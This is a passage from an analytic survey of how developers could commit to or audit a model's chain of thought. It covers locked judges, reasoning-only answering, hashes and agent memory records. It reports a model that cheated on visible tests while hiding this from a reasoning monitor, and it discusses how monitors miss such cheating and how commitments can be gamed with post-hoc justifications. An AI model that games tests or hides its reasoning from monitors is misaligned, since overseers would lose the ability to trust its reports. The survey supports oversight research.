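In one experiment, a small model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by passing the tests it could see, while hiding this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The new training raised the share of cheating solutions that the monitor caught from 1.4 to 37.4 percent, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. Rewarding the model just for writing more raised the share caught to only 3.9 percent, so the extra length of the reasoning explains little of the gain. Even after the new training, the monitor missed most of the cheating.

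Anwar and colleagues point out that such a gain can occur either because the model describes what it was already doing or because it switches to different behavior that comes with more informative reasoning. The reward doesn't favor either one. It also doesn't require the reasoning to include *why* the model chose an output, so an argument for sand with no mention of the user could still score well.

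### How a settled answer can still get through

Removing the question from the answering step doesn't affect how the model writes its reasoning. If the model has settled on B by the end of the prompt, it can write "The answer is B" for the answering step to copy. The final answer would then pass any test of whether it depends on the written text, even though the model chose it before writing.

Viteri and colleagues concede that their model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a post-hoc chain that happens to be correct. They think this is unlikely because the reasoning has a length limit, because training penalizes unusual text, and because a hard problem can't be solved just by reading it. The last reason is convincing for a sum of 15 numbers but much less so for ARC Challenge, where the model Lanham and colleagues tested was right 88 percent of the time without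 any reasoning. A limit of 50 tokens doesn't help there either, since naming an option takes only one or two. Wang and colleagues avoid training on the reasoning alone from the start, partly because they say it could produce "traces that simply reveal the answer".

A developer could delete every sentence that states the answer before passing the reasoning on. That would remove a bare assertion but not a biased argument, like the one about sand forming a new layer. Removing the question may even make such an argument more likely to affect the answer, because the answering step can't compare the reasoning with the question. If the question were included, that step might detect a misreading, as when a model writes "children pay half" but then uses the wrong fare.

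The fine-tuning in *CASE* doesn't address this problem, although its examples include false opinions from a professor. The reasoning in those examples is fixed and correct, so the model learns to give the answer that reasoning supports, but not to keep the professor's opinion from influencing reasoning it writes itself. Factored decomposition is the only design here that shields part of the writing from a cue, which is probably why it reduced the effect of a user's suggestion so much.

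Hiding the question is also unnecessary for some tasks. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) analyzes problems whose steps have to be done one after another. It argues that accuracy on the most extreme of these depends entirely on the content of the reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with text that doesn't depend on its content lowers accuracy to what the model could have achieved without the reasoning, however the model was trained. In experiments, Jia and Mu similarly found that answers came to depend on the reasoning as tasks approached the limit of a model's ability.

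Making the answer depend on the written reasoning alone therefore has the largest effect on easy questions, where the answer wouldn't otherwise depend on the reasoning. But on easy questions the model's answer is also most likely to be determined before it writes any reasoning, and the model can meet the requirement by writing that answer into the text.

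## Fixing the evidence before a judgement is made

Another approach is to make a model collect evidence and commit to it before reaching a verdict. Researchers have tried this mainly on language models that act as judges. Developers use these models to compare pieces of writing because human graders are slow and expensive.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports the most direct test. In its protocol, Proof-Before-Preference, a judge compares two summaries of the same document in three turns.

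1. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, citing the passages that support each note. It gives no verdict, and the protocol then locks the notes against editing.
2. Using only the locked notes, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. The judge combines the scores, picks the better summary or declares a tie, and justifies the verdict by referring to the notes.

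They compared this with a plain judge, which gives a verdict and a brief explanation, and with a structured judge, which considers the same four criteria without locking anything. Five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters served as judges on a new dataset of 1,000 summaries. In most of the tests, the same language model had written both summaries, so neither was clearly better. Two people checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties.

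Each judge saw the summaries under five conditions:

- with no labels;
- with "true" labels, which attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older program that extracts sentences from the document;
- with those labels swapped;
- with a credible but uninformative badge;
- with swapped labels that the researchers corrected after the first verdict.

When one model had written both summaries, even the "true" label was wrong about summary 2. This doesn't matter for the test, since no label should have affected the verdict.

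### How far the labels moved the verdicts

The simplest measure is how much more often a judge picks the favored summary once the labels appear:

shift = max(0, p(favored summary | labels) − p(favored summary | no labels))

The plain Llama-3.1-8B judge chose summary 1 in 47 percent of comparisons without labels and 86 percent with "true" labels, a shift of 39 percentage points. Tapwal and colleagues' main measure divides this shift by the sum of all increases, including any increase in ties or in choices of the other summary, which hides the size of the effect. The plain judge never tied in these conditions, so its score had to be 1 for any shift toward the favored summary, however small, and 0 otherwise.

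The raw verdicts are more informative. The table averages the published counts over the five judges.

| Condition | Plain: chose summary 1 (%) | Structured: chose summary 1 (%) | Structured: tie (%) | Locked: chose summary 1 (%) | Locked: tie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 50.6 | 14.5 | 76.3 | 5.4 | 89.3 |
| "True" labels | 92.2 | 78.6 | 14.4 | 5.8 | 88.7 |
| Swapped labels | 86.2 | 78.1 | 14.0 | 5.7 | 88.7 |
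| Uninformative badge | 75.8 | 57.7 | 15.8 | 5.9 | 88.6 |

The labels barely affected the locked judge. They raised the structured judge's choices of summary 1 by 64 points, compared with 42 for the plain judge, so telling a judge to think about criteria did not protect it from the labels.

The results for swapped labels are hard to interpret. If the judges had preferred whichever summary was labeled as a language model's work, swapping the labels should have made them choose summary 2, but the plain and structured judges still mostly chose summary 1. The body of the paper counts summary 2 as the favored side here and reports almost no anchoring in the plain judge, but the appendix describes the same judge as strongly anchored to summary 1. The counts show that adding labels changed the verdicts, but not that the judges were following the content of the labels.

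When the researchers corrected the swapped labels, the plain judges changed 76 to 85 percent of their verdicts, the structured judges 76 to 82 percent, and the locked judges 5 to 22 percent. Some of these changes may be a reaction to being corrected. The plain Mistral-7B judge chose summary 1 every time under both the "true" and the swapped labels, yet it changed 76 percent of its verdicts after the correction.

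The locked judges' revisions also suggest that the labels still affected their verdicts despite the lock. If the notes had stayed fixed and the scores had come only from them, correcting a label would have changed nothing. But the locked Gemma-2-9B judge changed 22 percent of its verdicts. Only 7.7 percent of its verdicts under swapped labels had favored either summary, so at least 14 percent of all its verdicts must have changed from a tie to a preference.

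### How far the explanations moved

An explanation can change to suit a cue even when the verdict doesn't. To measure this, Tapwal and colleagues took the comparisons where a judge's verdict stayed the same and converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The change between explanations x and y is

δ(x, y) = (1 − cos(x, y)) / 2

which is 0 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. They also checked whether each explanation's language matched the cue. They report these measures by protocol for two further tests, one that padded a summary with redundant text and one that rewrote it in a more confident tone. The ranges cover the five judges.

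| Test and measure | Plain | Structured | Locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding: shift toward the padded summary | 0.04–0.11 | 0.09–0.14 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Padding: change in explanation | 0.14–0.18 | 0.22–0.28 | 0.08–0.11 |
| Padding: explanations matching the cue (%) | 30–55 | 48–70 | 15–26 |
| Confident tone: shift toward the confident summary | 0.04–0.11 | 0.08–0.14 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Confident tone: change in explanation | 0.13–0.18 | 0.22–0.28 | 0.08–0.11 |
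| Confident tone: explanations matching the cue (%) | 48–67 | 50–70 | 18–26 |

The locked judge's explanations were the most stable, but its prompt asked for one sentence referring to the notes, while the other judges wrote two to four sentences. Short explanations of ties are probably similar regardless of the cue.

For the label conditions, the paper reports the change in explanations only by judge, with values of roughly 0.75 to 0.81. Under the formula, 0.75 means a cosine of −0.5, which would be surprising for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. These figures are weak evidence about labels, and they don't provide any about the lock.

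### What the comparison isolates

The published prompt instructs the judge to write notes and then score "using only" those notes, but it doesn't enforce this lock, because the document, both summaries and their labels remain in view. The judge could therefore use the labels when scoring. The labels were also visible while it wrote the notes, so they could bias the notes just as the user's remark biased the argument about sand, and locking the notes would preserve that bias.

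The locked judge also differed from the structured one in having to cite passages, give numerical scores and write a shorter justification. Nobody tested a judge that wrote the same notes without being told they were locked, so the experiment can't show how much the lock itself contributed.

Frequent ties also make the stability scores hard to interpret. Without labels, the locked judges tied in 82 to 94 percent of comparisons. Most of those ties were probably right, given what the two human checkers found. But a judge that always answered "tie" would have scored perfectly for stability and been useless on summaries that differed in quality. In another test, the judges did overwhelmingly prefer language-model summaries to extracted ones, but the paper doesn't report those results separately for each protocol.

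Even a perfectly stable judge could give unfaithful explanations. It might always choose the summary with more numbers and explain the choice by praising that summary's clarity. Tapwal and colleagues describe stability under irrelevant cues as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. They do not report confidence intervals.

### A lock that software enforces

*Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) used two separate model calls to ensure that the evidence was fixed before the judge chose between two answers. In the first call, the judge read both answers and recorded evidence about each without saying which was better. Software saved the record and computed a hash, a short code that would reveal any later change. The second call received only that record and chose A, B or a tie. This procedure imposed reasoning-only answering on models that had no special training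 for it.

Singh compared the enforced lock with three other protocols: a standard judge, a structured judge that recorded evidence and gave its verdict in one call, and a stricter lock that assessed each answer in a separate call. Under each protocol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 judged 1,500 pairs of answers in both orders, for a total of 24,000 judgments. People had stated a preference for one answer in each pair. Some of the figures below for changed verdicts are calculated from published differences.

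| Protocol | Agrees with people: Claude (%) | Agrees with people: GPT-5 (%) | Verdict changes with order: Claude (%) | Verdict changes with order: GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.3 | 75.8 | 10.9 | 8.3 |
| Structured, one call | 76.0 | 75.6 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| Evidence lock | 71.7 | 70.0 | 18.9 | 15.9 |
| Lock with separate assessments | 67.3 | 69.2 | 18.6 | 12.7 |

The lock made the judges less accurate and about twice as sensitive to the order of the answers. Agreement was lower than with the standard judge for both models on all three datasets. The lock also increased the number of tokens Claude wrote per judgment from 1,279 to 4,183.

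Recording evidence did no harm in the structured protocol, so the loss came from another change the lock made. Singh notes that the lock added a call, separated the two stages, froze the record and removed the original answers, and that the experiment can't separate their effects. Removing the answers is the most likely cause, because the second call couldn't recover anything the notes had left out. The first call also had to avoid saying which answer was better, which may have kept useful comparisons out of the record. Ties may also explain part of the drop. Every pair had a human favorite, so a tie counted as a disagreement, and a judge working from incomplete notes might declare more ties.

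Singh didn't test misleading labels, and Tapwal and colleagues didn't test whether their locked judge could still find the better summary when the difference was real. These studies therefore don't establish that a locked judge can both resist misleading labels and recognize real differences. Singh recommends keeping the record for auditing and letting the final judge see the original answers as well, but the judge could then base its decision directly on those answers, which the lock was meant to prevent.

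### Fixing the criteria before seeing the work

A developer can also fix the scoring standard before the judge sees any of the texts. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, had a model turn a human scoring guide into a checklist with rules about what counts as evidence. Software hashed the checklist and reused it unchanged for every text in the task. The judge marked each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and software checked the cited evidence where it could. For example, marks of 2, 2, 1 and 0 on four items give 5 out of 8, or 0.625, which the system converts to the scoring scale. Finally, the system adjusts the scores to match human grading habits, using 200 human-scored examples.

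The researchers then removed the lock, so GPT-4o-mini had to interpret the original guide anew each time. The scores below measure agreement with human graders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Task | Locked checklist | No lock |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.708 | 0.677 |
| Summaries | 0.398 | 0.341 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.529 | 0.506 |
| Descriptions of structured data | 0.614 | 0.548 |

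All four scores fell, but the margins of error are too wide for any single drop to be convincing. Removing the last step of the adjustment to human grading lowered agreement by at least as much on every task. The fixed checklist probably helps. Unlike Singh's lock, it leaves the text in view during scoring.

Writing a checklist before the judge reads an essay prevents the essay from influencing the checklist, but an irrelevant detail in the essay can still influence how the judge marks each item. Hong and colleagues measured agreement with people, not whether the marks reveal what influenced the judge. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) treats letting outsiders trace a score to evidence and keeping irrelevant cues from distorting the judge's decision as separate challenges. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, scores each criterion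 in a separate call so that an impression on one doesn't affect the others. It makes reasoning before the score optional because the evidence that it helps is mixed.

### Preregistration

Scientists preregister studies for a similar reason. They publicly record what they will measure or how they will analyze it before they have the results. Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten independent outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A researcher who picks the main outcome afterwards can present whichever one looked significant as the purpose of the trial.

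In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large US government-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onward, only 2 (8 percent) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

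Registration therefore coincides exactly with date, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some possibilities. For example, the later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, and most had industry support, which should have favored positive results. But they note that approvals of new heart drugs had been declining since about 1998, so the later drugs may have been less effective.

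Their best evidence that registration had an effect comes from within the later trials. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the declared main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, nearly half of the trials might have reported a success.

Comparisons in other fields give mixed results. *Preregistration in practice* found that preregistered psychology studies had larger samples than similar studies without preregistration, but no fewer positive results and no smaller effects. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of cancer drugs were as likely as unregistered ones to favor the drug. Results look more promising for registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the outcome.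 According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, these tend to contain fewer positive findings, and reviewers rated their methods as more rigorous. Unlike a recorded plan alone, a registered report also removes much of the reward for a positive result.

### Recording an examination before revealing the case

Much like a judge who sees labels, forensic scientists can be swayed by information beyond the evidence they examine. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 percent of their earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

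One remedy is sequential unmasking, proposed for DNA evidence in the 2008 letter *Sequential Unmasking*. The examiner analyzes and documents the crime-scene trace before seeing the suspect's sample. In *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), Dror, Thompson and colleagues point out that the original procedure let examiners revise their analysis without limit as long as they documented the changes. They argue that documentation makes a biased change easier to see but doesn't prevent it. They suggest limiting the number of changes, allowing additions but not deletions, or requiring a second examiner's review before anyone changes a judgment made with high confidence.

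In a study by Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014), *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*, software made 170 examiners mark the features of a crime-scene print before it displayed the print to compare. The examiners could then revise their marks, and the software recorded every change. They added or deleted at least one minutia, a point where a ridge ends or splits, in 90.3 percent of correct identifications and 28.1 percent of correct exclusions.

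Most of these changes were probably harmless. A panel that reviewed a small sample found the majority reasonable, since a clear print can draw attention to details that are easy to miss in a smudged one. The only false identification was an extreme case, in which the examiner first marked 17 minutiae, then deleted 16 and added 13 new ones. The first record made these changes visible but didn't prevent them. The study had no group that worked in the ordinary way, so it can't show whether recording first reduces errors.

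An experiment with 252 people involved in investigating deaths shows more directly that a fixed first judgment may do little to restrain a second one. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) used four cases of a single gunshot wound. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs, along with a story and scene photographs suggesting either suicide or homicide. Participants gave one verdict after the first set of information and another after the second, and they couldn't change the first. The table totals the suicide and homicide verdicts across the four cases.

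| Order of information | First verdict, suicide : homicide | Final verdict, suicide : homicide |
|---|---|---|
| Autopsy, then suicide story | 18 : 66 | 94 : 5 |
| Suicide story, then autopsy | 69 : 7 | 59 : 20 |
| Autopsy, then homicide story | 16 : 76 | 6 : 99 |
| Homicide story, then autopsy | 1 : 95 | 4 : 82 |

Recording an autopsy verdict first didn't stop the story from influencing the final verdict. Final verdicts followed the suicide story more closely when the autopsy came first than when it came second. However, many responses were missing, often more than 40 percent in a group, and this comparison leaves out other verdicts such as "undetermined". Changing the verdict was also often sensible, because investigators usually need to know the circumstances of a death to classify it. The first verdict was still useful because it showed how much of the final verdict came from the story.

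### Where the comparison with a model fails

Preregistration and sequential unmasking both require a person to commit to something before seeing certain information. A researcher fixes the analysis plan before the results exist, and an examiner describes the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's. A model has usually read the whole prompt, including any cue, before it commits to a chain of thought, and it receives no new information between the reasoning and the answer. This is closer to a researcher registering an analysis after looking at the data.

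Removing a cue is also easier with a model than with a human examiner, who can't forget a confession after hearing about it. A developer can start a new context that never contained the cue. In the chemistry example, a model could write notes on ice, sand, iron and glass from a prompt without the user's remark. The developer could then prevent changes to the notes and reveal the remark only if it mattered to the question. Factored decomposition, which reduced the effect of a user's suggestion, works in a similar way.

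Neither Tapwal and colleagues nor Singh tested this order. Tapwal and colleagues' last condition comes closest, but it starts with the wrong labels instead of no labels. The procedure would also require the developer to know which part of the prompt to withhold, and a label is easier to identify than the names in the résumé experiment.

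## What commitment adds to an ordinary log

An ordinary log can support nearly all of the tests described so far if it contains the whole prompt, the exact text of the reasoning, the answer, and enough detail about the model and its settings for someone to run it again. An auditor with such a log can cut the train-ticket reasoning short after its second sentence, change the children's fare, or repeat the chemistry question without the user's remark. No one needs to have frozen the reasoning for these tests, so the value of commitment depends partly on how useful the log already is.

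### How informative the reasoning already is

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered two-option questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, usually one that differed in one or two details. They predicted once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

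gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 80 percent with it, the gain is 0.1/0.3, or about 33 percent. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent.

A general account of heart disease might help the predictors just as much, whichever model wrote it. To check, the researchers substituted explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the other models were stronger, so those explanations probably contain something that only the model has access to. Tests with chains of thought led to the same conclusion. The researchers randomized whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so these gains didn't depend on every explanation coming first.

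Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. Nothing in the first explanation would make a reader doubt the principle. Running the second case exposed the inconsistency, which freezing the first explanation would not have done.

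METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) gives a different kind of evidence that chains of thought are useful. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer, so a model that now answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others took work to use, such as an email saying that the answer was 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta.

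METR examined 21,272 chains in which the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning. Only three plausibly failed both to show the steps for working out the clue and to acknowledge using it. This standard is looser than in most cue tests. A model could pass by writing that it had dreamed about multiplying 8 by 2 and adding 7, because the steps are there even though the stated source is false. When the models had to mention the clue itself, they weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues. The looser standard partly answers Zaman and Srivastava's objection that leaving out a hint doesn't make reasoning unfaithful.

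METR also gave another model, o3, each problem, chain of thought and answer, but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether the original model had really solved the problem. It flagged 99.3 percent of the chains that used a clue and 3.8 percent of the others. Even that false-alarm rate is a problem if clue use is rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, o3 would correctly flag about 99 and wrongly flag about 376, so nearly four in five flags would be false.

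The test also favored the detector, because the models couldn't solve these problems and so struggled to write a convincing derivation that avoided the clue. A model can easily write a plausible argument for sand or for rusting. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* accepts that hidden information can bias plausible reasoning in ways that are hard to detect, but argues that this doesn't permit complex scheming. A model that has to keep a plan out of its chain of thought can do much less reasoning to carry it out.

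That argument depends on models continuing to need the text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better can also reason better without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can make models better at controlling what their chains contain. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their chains of thought.

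Both a log and a frozen chain miss reasoning that happens outside the text, and a model's design may affect how much reasoning happens there. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) describes concern over reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a design that can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes a token. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable.

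### Proving that nobody changed the text

Whoever keeps a log can usually edit it. A company embarrassed by its model's argument about sand could replace it with a better one. A cryptographic commitment makes that kind of edit detectable, and the company doesn't have to publish the reasoning right away. It computes a hash of the reasoning and a long random value, and publishes the result before the answer:

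c = hash("Settling sand forms a new layer … so the answer is B", 8392017465…)

Later, the company releases the text and the random value. Anyone can then recompute the hash, and if even one letter has changed, the result won't match c. Without the random value, an outsider could hash likely texts until one matched and learn the reasoning before the release.

This proves that the text existed when the company published c and has not changed since, but not that the model wrote it before choosing B. The company could let the model answer, have it write a justification, publish the hash of that justification, and only then release the answer. It could also generate 20 chains, publish a hash of each, and later reveal the one that looked best.

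Including the prompt, the model version and the random seed in the hash would make both tricks harder, as long as an auditor could rerun the model and reproduce its output exactly. The auditor still wouldn't know whether the chain caused the answer, because the hash would be valid even if the answering step ignored the chain.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMMARK*, use commitments for a related purpose, which is to show which system wrote an AI agent's long-term memory. Such an agent regularly has to decide which stored note to update, which notes to link and how to word a new one. With MemMark, the model proposes several options and gives each a weight. Software then picks one at random according to the weights, using a secret key, and stores

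commitment = hash(context, options, weights, chosen option, embedded bits, keyed value)

where the embedded bits are part of a hidden owner's mark. The software hashes these commitments together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains, which it signs. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To check one record out of 1,024, a verifier needs only ten other hashes, so individual records can be checked even after much of the log is gone. In tests, MemMark recovered a complete 40-bit mark from the final state of the memory alone, and the agents' average score on a memory benchmark stayed at 99.6 percent of its usual level.

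MemMark doesn't commit to chains of thought, but it lets a verifier with the key confirm that the recorded weights produced the choice, which a hash of a chain doesn't allow. Software makes the choice from those weights, so the verifier can replay it. The record still doesn't show why the model gave one note a weight of 0.7 and another 0.3. The replay would succeed even if a misleading cue had affected the weights.

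Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a standard format for records of an agent's reasoning. Each record would state what the agent claimed, what evidence it offered, what was missing and the verdict. Their main rule is "no durable state change without a record", so an agent couldn't save a memory or carry out a plan until it had written one. They compare TRACE to a flight recorder, which doesn't fly the aircraft, and say that TRACE doesn't itself improve reasoning.

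Chang and Chang illustrate TRACE with an invented flood rescue. A model assigns high confidence to a plan, but other scores suggest that the situation is unfamiliar. The system therefore marks the plan as on hold in the record and requests a drone observation. After the observation, the agent adds a revision without deleting the original claim, and the system approves a different route. TRACE is a proposal, and Chang and Chang leave its evaluation to future work.

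Under the rule, a verdict of "hold" would stop the plan, but the reasons listed beside it might have had no effect. An agent that had already chosen a route could fill in the fields to justify it.

### A worked example with a cue

Suppose a user's remark favors option A. Without the remark, 30 percent of the model's chains support A, and the answer always follows the chain. With the remark, 60 percent of the chains support A, and the answer follows the chain only 80 percent of the time. The other 20 percent of the time, the model answers A regardless of the chain.

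| Arrangement | Calculation | Rate of A |
|---|---|---|
| Logging or freezing alone | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 | 68% |
| Reasoning-only answering | 0.60 | 60% |
| Remark hidden until the reasoning is frozen | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 | 44% |
| Remark hidden, and reasoning-only answering | 0.30 | 30% |

Freezing the chain of thought leaves the rate at 68 percent because the remark affects both the chain before the freeze and the answering step after it. Hiding the remark while the model reasons removes 24 of the 38 extra percentage points, and having the model answer from its reasoning alone removes 8. Doing both brings the rate back to 30 percent.

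Other numbers would reverse the ranking. If the remark raised the share of chains for A to only 35 percent, but the answering step ignored the chain half the time, the rate with logging alone would be 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.35, or 67.5 percent. Reasoning-only answering would lower it to 35 percent, but hiding the remark would lower it only to 65 percent. A developer would need to rerun logged cases to find out which problem was larger.

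In the original example, a reader of the log would notice a problem only when the chain argued against A and the answer was A anyway, which happens in 0.20 × 0.40, or 8 percent, of cases. In another 12 percent, the answering step also ignores the chain, but the chain argues for A, so the record looks consistent. Hiding the remark until the freeze raises the share of visible contradictions to 0.20 × 0.70, or 14 percent, because fewer chains agree with the remark when the model writes them before seeing it.

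The reader can't tell which chains argue for A only because of the remark, but running the same prompts without the remark would show the rate falling from 68 to 30 percent, and an ordinary log is enough for that comparison.

### Which failures each arrangement addresses

The table compares the arrangements on four failures. "Reveals" means that a check can expose the failure, though not in every case.

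| Arrangement | Later editing | Ignored reasoning | Settled answer | Cue-shaped reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log that people can only read | Untouched | Reveals if the text and answer conflict | Untouched | Untouched unless the text mentions the cue |
| Log plus a model to rerun | Untouched | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals if the auditor removes the right cue |
| Log plus a published hash | Reveals | Same as the log | Same as the log | Same as the log |
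| Frozen reasoning | Prevents while the freeze holds | Same as the log | Same as the log | Same as the log |
| Reasoning-only answering | Reveals edits that would change the answer | Prevents | Untouched | Untouched |
| Cue hidden until the reasoning is frozen | Prevents while the freeze holds | Untouched | Prevents only if the cue would have caused it | Prevents for that cue |

The hash and the freeze differ from an ordinary log only in the first column. They matter most when the reader doesn't trust whoever keeps the record, as in a lawsuit or an accident investigation. A developer studying its own model benefits much more from being able to rerun it.

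If the model answers from its reasoning alone, an auditor can detect some edits by rerunning the answering step on the stored text. This setup doesn't prevent the model from choosing an answer early and writing that choice into its reasoning.

### What commitment costs

Computing a hash takes almost no time and doesn't change the answer, but the rules that change how the model answers can make it perform worse. Removing the question lowered accuracy in several of the experiments described earlier, especially on exam questions, and locking a judge's notes made the judge agree with people less often.

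The model also has to finish a committed chain before it can begin the answer. Reasoning models already work this way, and the wait can be long. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. In its sample figures for one response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. A separate answering step would add another call, in which the model has to reread all the reasoning.

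How much self-correction the model loses depends on when its reasoning is frozen. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, says that Claude tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail. Freezing the reasoning at the end keeps all of this, while freezing it after a first draft would lock in mistakes before the model had a chance to find them.

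Agents are harder to handle because both companies' models can reason between tool calls. If an agent froze its whole plan before looking anything up, it couldn't respond to what it found. A better rule would let it add reasoning but not delete any, with a separate hash for each addition. TRACE uses additions of this kind, and Dror and colleagues suggested much the same thing for forensic examiners. The record would then show when the agent's reasoning changed.

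### When users see only a summary

All of this assumes access to the model's actual reasoning, which people who use the leading commercial models through an API generally don't have. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary. OpenAI and Google also return summaries through their APIs, and Google describes its policy in *Gemini thinking*.

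| Developer and models covered | Raw reasoning | Summary | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, up to Claude Fable 5.2 | Not available | Off by default on recent models | Included |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Not available | On request | On request |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 and 3 | Not available | Off by default | Included |

All three companies charge for the full reasoning, even when the user sees none of it. Anthropic has a different model write the summary. Google Cloud's *Thinking* first says that the panel in Agent Studio shows the "full thinking process", but later says that it contains a summary.

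Developers withhold the text mainly to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's output. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls chains of thought a prime target and warns that the resulting models may lack the original's safety measures. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI report in which models trained on exact reasoning did better than models trained on summaries. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra.

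O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need to see it to notice when an agent is going wrong. The objection has some force, because models in Young's experiments acknowledged hints far more often in their reasoning than in their final responses. A summary of the reasoning might leave out such an acknowledgment, and the user couldn't tell whether it had.

Committing to a summary fixes only what the summarizer wrote. A user can't run truncation or corruption tests on the summary, because it was not an input to the answering step. In von Recum and colleagues' experiments, even a paraphrase of the reasoning could change the answer.

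The encrypted copies come closer to a real commitment. When a program receives Claude's output piece by piece, the encrypted reasoning arrives just before the text of the answer. A user could save it, or send its hash to a third party, before seeing any of the answer. But the companies provide these copies so that a model can continue its reasoning in a later turn. Anyone who wanted to read the reasoning would need the company to decrypt it and would have to trust the result.

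Anthropic and OpenAI also limit how outsiders can change a model's reasoning. Anthropic's system ignores any text that a user inserts in place of hidden reasoning. According to O'Shei, OpenAI's system drops protected reasoning if someone edits an earlier message. These rules help protect the reasoning from tampering and copying, but they also prevent outside auditors from altering it to see whether the answer changes too.

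Models that anyone can download don't have these limits. *What is reasoning* points out that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss writes its reasoning as ordinary text in a marked section before the answer, so a user can store it, hash it, cut it short or change it. With a closed model, an outside auditor can still send the same prompt with and without a suspected cue and compare the answers, which requires no access to the reasoning.
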